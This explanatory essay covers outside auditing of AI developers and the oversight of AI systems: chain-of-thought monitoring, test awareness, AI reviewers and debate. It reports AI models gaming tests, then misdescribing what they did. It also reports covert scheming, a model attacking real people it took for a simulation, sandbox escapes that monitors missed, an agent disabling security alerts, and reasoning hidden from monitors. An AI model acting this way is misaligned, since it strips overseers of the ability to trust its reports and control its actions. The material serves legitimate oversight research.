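| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Can discuss confidential matters only with authorised staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers | One training run at first, with a broader check of monitoring still under discussion |
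| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI voluntarily offered outside assessors more access than most companies would have given a year earlier. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with them, said they would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also said that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors.

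Critics compared the terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An assessor could learn from those messages what staff were worried about before anyone wrote a formal report. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

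Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) In October, METR had proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than this proposal.

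Thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor could find a model's behaviour acceptable without learning that managers had ignored warnings about it. The July inquiry also left out this subject.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses an important concession that Apollo Research won from OpenAI, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing. They could not have known this about a company that left METR's four-company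 exercise silently.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo used that freedom within three weeks. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the access the company initially planned to give, Infobae reports. Chen said assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and its monitors, had contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

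The two accounts may both be accurate. The largest run of reinforcement learning is a sensible place to start, because a model may learn there to do whatever its scorer rewards. But Apollo agreed to assess four claims, and this run is mainly relevant to the first, that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control. Another claim is that models have not tried to undermine that control while working inside OpenAI. To judge that claim, Apollo needs records of how staff have used the models.

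Even for the claim about training, one run may be too few. Suppose a company has carried out ten training runs, two of which produced models with a dangerous habit. An evaluator who examines one run at random has a 20 per cent chance of including a bad one. Examining five at random raises that chance to 78 per cent. If the company picks the run, the evaluator cannot calculate the chance without knowing why the company chose it.

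UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo limited access to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and let OpenAI withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible or would put security or intellectual property at risk. According to Infobae, Nightingale thinks this access is insufficient and expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would embarrass OpenAI, so Apollo has some bargaining power. METR had less during its four-company exercise because a company that disliked the process could leave.

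Transluce had already said that the access it had for its own assessment was not comparable to an employee's. Its chief executive had signed the September letter asking for employee-level access. Evaluators can agree on high standards and still accept much less, because the alternative may be no access.

### What directors learn

The fourth layer of the accord, a committee of directors, can in principle overrule a company's managers. But directors mostly work part time and learn about the company from the people they supervise.

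OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned the company's start-up fund. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some of those directors also felt they knew too little about his other investments to judge how he might gain from OpenAI's deals.

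A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety had not caused it. The episode shows that directors who can remove a chief executive may still lack information they consider basic, but it does not show that the board missed a dangerous model.

In 2024 OpenAI gave its directors more formal power over safety by turning its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee that can delay a model's release, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. The committee can use this power only if it hears about a problem in time. Before the July incident, even the leaders in charge of handling incidents did not know about the agents' message board.

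In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and other companies argued in an open letter, quoted in InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, that special corporate structures could not overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. They wanted employees to be able to raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators. The AI Evaluator Forum's proposal to let evaluators speak directly to the board would give directors a second source of information that managers do not control.

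### What governments can see

Governments have mostly seen AI models shortly before their public release. In 2024 OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next major model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported working with the US and British institutes and giving outside assessors early versions of its o3 model. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare.

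Testing before release misses how companies use models internally. A company may let an internal model write code, start training runs and direct other models, often with fewer safeguards than a model released to customers would have. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how laws and proposals from 2025 deal with such models.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns. But the state receives the summaries without the test data behind them and has no independent way to verify them. The law also requires companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but it does not define "extensively".

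New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and creates a register of large developers. The register does not identify the models they run internally. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, a company must give regulators a detailed report when it puts a model on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, and a report if there is a serious incident.

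A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a company's code, training data and model. Kwon and Casper argue that this power is circular when a company never releases the model, because officials must identify the company before they can demand the information they would need to identify it. The FAA had a similar problem with Boeing, since it could demand documents but did not know that the important ones existed.

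The argument is strongest for a developer nobody has heard of. A regulator can require a known company, such as OpenAI or Google, to list every model above a certain size that its employees use, with penalties for omissions, even if the regulator doesn't know about any particular model. Officials would then know what to ask for, but they would still need inspectors or informants to discover a false list. Internal models also change quickly. Kwon and Casper describe one that passes an assessment in January and then changes every day in February through further training and new tools. Each change may be too small to require a report.

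They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where the FDA sees the plans before testing begins. AI law has started to move in the same direction. Illinois has enacted SB 315, and auditors' access to non-public information is becoming a legal obligation, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). California has also sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. The lawsuit allows the state to seek documents that invited evaluators could not insist on seeing.

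### How much access an audit needs

Companies and evaluators argue mostly about access to the model, but an auditor also needs data and computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far each of the three can make up for a lack of the others in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small AI systems as auditors, then varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how large the auditor was.

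The first task was to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently. With a reasonably large auditor, asking the model more questions cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while looking inside the model cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the difference between the groups appears in the model's answers, and averaging more answers gives a better estimate.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's question with the model's response to a different question. The score is the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen substituted response as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5 however many questions it asked. The average score rose to roughly 0.69 as the auditor saw more of the model's internal calculations.

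The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. An auditor with 3,000 examples and no access to the models' internal layers scored 0.90. With access to a single layer, an auditor scored 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Access to more layers raised the score very little. But even with full access and the most data, the auditors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the researchers tested them on kinds of lies that were not in their training data.

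A company can therefore sometimes protect its secrets by offering an auditor more data or computing power instead of deeper access, but not when the auditor needs to check whether the company's own evidence is genuine. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and in the main test the models told lies that the researchers' dataset had instructed them to tell. The experiments also leave out internal messages, interviews and records of how staff use a model, and much of the dispute at OpenAI is about these.

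### Trade secrets and evaluators' ties

Companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who works for several developers may accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design. They think companies can manage most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and logs of every file an evaluator opens. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the researchers used company devices that never left the building, and staff accompanied them. These precautions reduce leaks, but they also let the company see what the evaluators examine.

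The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal calculations and substantial technical information. At the highest, they can inspect and retrain the whole model. A minor update might need only the lowest level, while a model far more capable than its predecessors might need the highest.

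Evaluators may also have ties to the companies they assess. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several research projects. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's project mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work. Such help may make models safer, but the public should not give it as much weight as an independent audit. A ban on every tie would exclude many of the people who understand these systems, much as strict conflict rules reduced the expertise on FDA committees. The AI Evaluator Forum would rule out ownership, significant other business and payment that depends on the findings.

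### Proposals for stronger oversight

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private regulators. Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator to achieve them. Competition would give regulators a reason to develop better methods, and a government could withdraw the licence of one that failed. Governments would need fewer experts of their own because they would check results instead of writing technical rules.

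The scheme works best for harms that happen often enough to be counted. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, a lax regulator and a strict one may have identical records for years. Companies would then have a reason to pick the lax one, as sellers of mortgage securities picked lenient rating agencies.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, and define four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires auditors to see more confidential information and examine the whole company, and the paper recommends that the leading developers adopt it soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not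 yet feasible.

These labels would help readers avoid mistaking a brief test for a thorough audit, but would not by themselves give auditors access to a company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a body that would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, with the government approving its standards. They would stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and they want urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. Gujarat's common fund for paying pollution auditors is one such alternative.

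State testing institutes do not need a company's fee and can work directly for the public. But they are short of expertise and computing power, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors. Institutes can pool their efforts, but taking part in a joint test does not give an institute control over it, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a study of three joint tests by an international network of ten institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers designed tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili, but Singapore and Britain led the work, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. An institute in that position may not be able to repeat the test when a new model appears.

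In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed requiring developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators, and letting the government block dangerous training. Companies could no longer withdraw, as they could in METR's exercise, which was weaker as a result. But officials would need enough expertise to judge when training is dangerous, or they would rely on the developers' advice. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

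Amodei also suggested that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators could use that time to test the stronger model. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues.

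## People supervising AI systems they cannot fully inspect

Even if OpenAI gave an evaluator everything the September letter asked for and a complete copy of the model, the evaluator would not know how the model reaches its decisions. The people who built it don't know either. A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next word. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's predictions improve and its answers earn higher scores. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows, so there is no record of them to consult.

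A developer can run an AI model on any input and record every calculation, but cannot yet say what most of those calculations mean. Volkswagen's engineers could have pointed to the code that recognised an emissions test, but if an AI model behaves differently during a test, the cause may lie in millions of weights that also affect its other behaviour, and no engineer put it there.

### What a supervisor can see

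The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, summarises its May 2026 report in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* The report drew on interviews with 25 experts and identified four things a supervisor can observe: what a model does, the chain of thought it writes, its internal calculations, and the messages it exchanges with other models.

Actions are the easiest to record. If an agent deletes a company's backups, the log will record it. But a log is much less useful when a harmful action looks like ordinary work, such as a subtle mistake in safety research. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, describes watching actions alone as a minimum level of oversight and the chain of thought as currently the most informative signal.

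Researchers often read an AI system's internal calculations with a probe, a simple program trained on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, to recognise the pattern that goes with each. Some developers have begun to use simple probes in their products, but more advanced methods are still experimental. In the lie-detection experiment by Goyal and colleagues, auditors with full access did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on.

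Outsiders usually see less than the developer does. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies let others observe, found in May that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning and that some of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary may leave out a sentence that a supervisor needs to see.

### The regulator's three limits, applied to a model

Some facts about a model do not exist until somebody runs it. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot put a model in every situation it might meet, so it tests some and studies how well the results carry over to others. A drug regulator has much the same problem, though another trial of a model may take minutes instead of years.

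Training partly eases the problem of dispersed knowledge by collecting an enormous amount of written knowledge in one model, but local facts still matter. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it took a user's instruction not to send Slack messages to cover them as well. A supervisor reading the agent's log would have needed to know what the instruction meant, which the user knew, and why the alerts mattered, which other staff knew.

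A model can also give a false account of what it has done, which resembles a firm's hidden information. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports a study in which AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each and checked whether they cheated, meaning they broke a rule or went outside the task to reach their goal. All five cheated. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI says its count is a lower bound because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

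A model's answer to "did you cheat?" is cheap talk, like the biased expert's advice in the pollution example, but the agency in that example knew the direction and size of the expert's bias. A supervisor may not know whether a model has any aim of its own, or whether its training gave it an accurate account of its behaviour to report. AISI does not think these models were trying to deceive anyone. An honest mistake misinforms the supervisor as much as a lie does, and the threat of punishment, which works on a firm hiding a document, does little to help with either.

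### Tests that a model may recognise

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of what they call scheming, in which a model appears to follow its developer's wishes while secretly pursuing something else. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes controlled tests that gave models a chance to scheme. The researchers counted covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information, and then trained two models to consider a written set of principles against deception before acting.

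Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of tests in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the smaller o4-mini, according to eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*. But the models' reasoning often included remarks that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and rarer when they added them. An unknown share of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

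Test results can be badly misleading if a model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of situations that it treats as real and never in a test that it detects. If it detects nine tests in ten, researchers will see misbehaviour in 1 per cent of their tests, a tenth of the true rate. Repeating the same tests would not correct the error, just as it would not have for Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests and lowered their emissions during them.

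Models now comment on being tested much more often in tests than in ordinary use. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an OpenAI study of six models from November 2026. Depending on the model, a suspicion of being tested appeared in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, but in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real sessions with the company's coding tool. The models evidently detected some difference between the two. These figures cover only suspicions that a model writes down.

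A model that is aware of a test may look worse than it is. OpenAI compared how models behaved in similar situations in tests and in real use, and found that the models that most often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in tests. A model may guess that a test measures whether it can finish a task, and ignore a warning in order to finish it. The tests were still somewhat useful for comparing models, because those that scored better also tended to behave better in real use.

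A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the model in replicas of the evaluation. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

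"It thought it was a test" is a poor excuse for a model's bad behaviour in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that nothing is real.

### What the chain of thought gives away

Researchers from several laboratories argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that written reasoning offers an unusual opportunity to oversee AI, but an imperfect and possibly fragile one. A model that works through a long problem in text leaves a record of its plans, which a second model can read before the first one acts. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

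OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) set out to measure this with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. They work in three ways:

- Researchers change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's answer changed.
- They set a problem with only a few routes to the answer, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems, and ask the monitor which route the model took.
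- They choose a behaviour they can measure independently, such as cheating on a programming task, and ask the monitor to predict it.

OpenAI's score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero. One that catches 90 per cent of real cases and clears 80 per cent of innocent ones scores 0.72.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Models did not become meaningfully harder to monitor over two large runs of reinforcement learning, though OpenAI warned that much larger runs might have a different effect. Asking the model follow-up questions also helped, mainly because its reasoning about the questions revealed more than its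 replies did.

OpenAI found that a small model reasoning at length could sometimes match a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. The small model needs more computing for the same work, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Each developer has a commercial reason to avoid this extra computing if its rivals avoid it.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (January 2026) described tests in which an agent tried to complete a secret side task while a monitor watched. When monitors could read GPT-5's reasoning, the share of side tasks they caught rose by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, but monitors already caught it very often without them.

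A model's written reasoning can still omit what influenced its answer. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, according to Exame. When the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications. But the steps a model writes may still show the influence of a hint it doesn't mention. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

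### Reasoning becomes less informative

Early in 2026, the outlook for monitoring AI models' reasoning seemed fairly good. OpenAI and several universities asked 13 models to solve problems while changing how they wrote out their reasoning. The models succeeded between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. OpenAI called this good news because a model that cannot control its written reasoning may also be unable to hide its plans from a monitor.

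Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released by September, succeeded at this 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on reasoning of the same length. When testers told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor reading only its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of cases, compared with nearly all for its predecessor. The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed the following month, wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

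Korbak was also among the researchers who looked for the causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Models could do more without written reasoning as they got better at predicting text during pretraining, the long first stage of training, and with some changes to their internal design. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over the reasoning they wrote. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

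This result is uncomfortable because better prediction is the purpose of pretraining. A developer could stop using a particular training method but is unlikely to stop trying to improve its models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks every leading laboratory to publish its own figures.

However, OpenAI's two measures are indirect. Inc. Russia notes that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. A model's ability to hide something is also not evidence that it intends to.

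AISI reported its own measurements on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The table shows two of them, as reported in the Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

| What AISI measured | Earlier models | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
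| Attempts to leave a weakly protected simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. AISI told the models to try to leave it, while a monitor watched their actions but could not see their reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The model refused in 64 per cent of runs. In 45 per cent of the remaining runs, or about 16 per cent of all runs, it escaped and the monitor missed it. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

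AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or needs a lot of reasoning. Recent models also struggled to control their reasoning over tens of thousands of words. But the institute saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

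Other forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that, without written reasoning, Astra can complete tasks of probably 15 to 40 minutes half the time. The same researchers had earlier used data up to April 2026 to predict that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

### AI reviewers

People cannot read everything that agents write, so developers use other models to read it first. When a model flags something, the system alerts a person or blocks the action automatically. This saves people a lot of reading, but they can still have much to review when the events they are looking for are rare.

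Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. An AI reviewer catches 80 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. It will raise about 1,008 alerts, of which eight are real. If a person needs five minutes for each alert, checking them all takes 84 hours, a full working day for more than ten people. Over 99 per cent of the alerts they check will be false, which gives them a reason to stop looking carefully.

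How well one AI model can monitor another depends partly on both models' abilities. METR found that models able to complete longer tasks were better both at monitoring and at completing side tasks without being caught by a monitor. When monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio between the two models' abilities seemed to predict how often the agent succeeded. A developer that uses an older, more trusted model to check its best one therefore has a weaker monitor.

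Using the newest model as the reviewer does not always solve this. In one simulated security test, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame. OpenAI did not say how many records it used or why the reviewer got worse. The reviewer may have accepted the agent's explanations, as some of METR's AI analysts did during the Hugging Face inquiry. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports other research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue.

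This is consistent with OpenAI's earlier finding that reading a model's reasoning usually helps a monitor. The reasoning is good evidence when it honestly records the model's plan, but if it contains a plausible excuse, a reviewer may dismiss actions that would have looked suspicious on their own. One sensible response is to have one reviewer judge the actions before another reads the reasoning.

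Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 20 per cent of violations will together miss only 4 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 20 per cent if they have the same blind spots. AISI has warned that models from one family may share blind spots. For a time, OpenAI asked AISI to use only OpenAI's own models to process full reasoning. Exame reports that, according to AISI, this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A company may have good security reasons for such a request, but it also gives the company some control over the tools used to evaluate it.

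### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI models should argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. A judge who could not find a mistake alone might recognise it once the opposing model had pointed it out.

Suppose a model claims that a calculation of 1,024 steps gives a certain result, and the judge has time to check only one step. An opponent says the result is wrong. The first model must then state the calculation's halfway result. If the opponent disputes that figure, the argument moves to the first half of the calculation. If it accepts the figure, the argument moves to the second half. They repeat this until, after ten rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check. If the original result was wrong, an opponent that knows the correct figures will always be able to lead the judge to a step that contains an error.

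*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theory of AI debate. If both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, though possibly only after an impractically long time. Real debaters do not play perfectly. One may present an argument with thousands of parts, one of which is false, and its opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty part. A newer version, prover-estimator debate, still works under certain mathematical conditions.

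Researchers have mostly tested debate on problems with known answers, so that they can tell when the judge is wrong. A strong model debates, while a weaker model or a person without expert knowledge judges. The results are mixed but fairly encouraging for weak judges:

- *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with showing a judge only the answer, or the answer with advice from one side, and found that debate helped weaker judges reward a stronger model correctly.
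- *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model using an AI judge's verdicts. Without an opponent, the model learned tricks such as declaring that the judge was convinced. With an opponent and a chance to reply, training under a weakened judge was nearly as accurate as training under the standard judge with an opponent but no reply.
- *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models settle their differences step by step instead of arguing. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3 per cent on average, but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent.

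The gain from cooperation appeared in one pair of models. Cooperation is also risky because two models that share a mistake will agree on it, and a weak judge will find their agreement reassuring. Debate has a similar weakness if the opponent has no reason to expose a falsehood, as when the two sides are firms that sell the same pesticide.

An AI judge may also be a poor substitute for a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared human and AI judges using the same debating model. People corrected their initial judgments during the debate, while the weaker models did not. Earlier experiments with AI judges may therefore have underestimated how much debate would help people. Those experiments also cannot show that a company could replace its human judges with cheap models.

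### Breaking work into parts

A supervisor can also divide a task into pieces small enough to check. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books this way. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, so people could judge each step without reading the book. The final summaries were as good as human-written ones for about 5 per cent of books.

This method works best for computer-checked proofs. A small program checks every step, so mathematicians can trust the proof without following the argument. They still have to confirm that the theorem as written in the computer's language is the one they meant to prove. Few other tasks break into steps that a program can check so exactly.

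Dividing the work can also hide problems in how the parts fit together, as happened with MCAS at Boeing. A person who approves changes to a program one small change at a time could miss such a problem, particularly if an AI agent chose how to divide the work. Someone therefore needs to check how the work was divided as well as each change.

### As the gap in ability grows

Studies so far suggest that oversight helps most when the overseer is not much less capable than the system it oversees. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues studied when weak language models can judge strong ones. *The Oversight Game* describes their result as showing that oversight succeeded in some conditions but broke down when the capability gap became too large.

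In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to work out how quickly oversight becomes less successful as the overseen system gets stronger. They had models of different ability play four games against each other: a debate, the party game Mafia, a contest to hide or find a flaw in computer code, and a simulated struggle for control. They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess, then calculated how well a trusted model could oversee a stronger one, which might in turn help to oversee one stronger still. With a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger player in chess would expect to score about 91 per cent, oversight succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in the debate game and 9 to 14 per cent in the other three. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that success declined in all four games as the stronger system improved.

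These are estimates from games, so the exact percentages may not apply to a company's agents. But a method that worked half the time would not justify letting a dangerous system act unsupervised. Debate did best partly because the honest side has an advantage when a judge can check its claims, which judges cannot do in every task.

By November, OpenAI had found GPT-6.2 Astra more aware of tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, better at evading monitors of its reasoning, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Monitors with access to both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. AISI has warned that, if present trends continue, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

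### When people stop checking

All these methods eventually depend on a person who notices when a machine is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to about 45 per cent. Expertise made the radiologists less likely to defer to wrong suggestions, but even the experts were often misled by them.

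People may also lose the skill they need to check a machine. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced the tool and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may explain some of the fall. The result fits the concern that FAA engineers lost technical insight as Boeing's staff took over more of the approvals.

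Supervisors at AI developers have less time to check each piece of AI work. According to a letter from AISI to the British prime minister, published on 30 November and reported by Inc. Russia, each OpenAI researcher directs agent work equal to nearly six eight-hour working days on an average day, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, a researcher who needed 24 minutes a day for checking in January would now need almost five hours. Most people with other work to do will check less, or hand the checking to another model.

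A company could have supervisors practise by requiring them to do some tasks without AI and by inserting known errors into agents' work to see who notices. The inserted errors would serve the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat, since the company would know the correct answers in advance. They would not show whether supervisors could catch mistakes that nobody at the company had thought of.

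### What a firm and a model do not have in common

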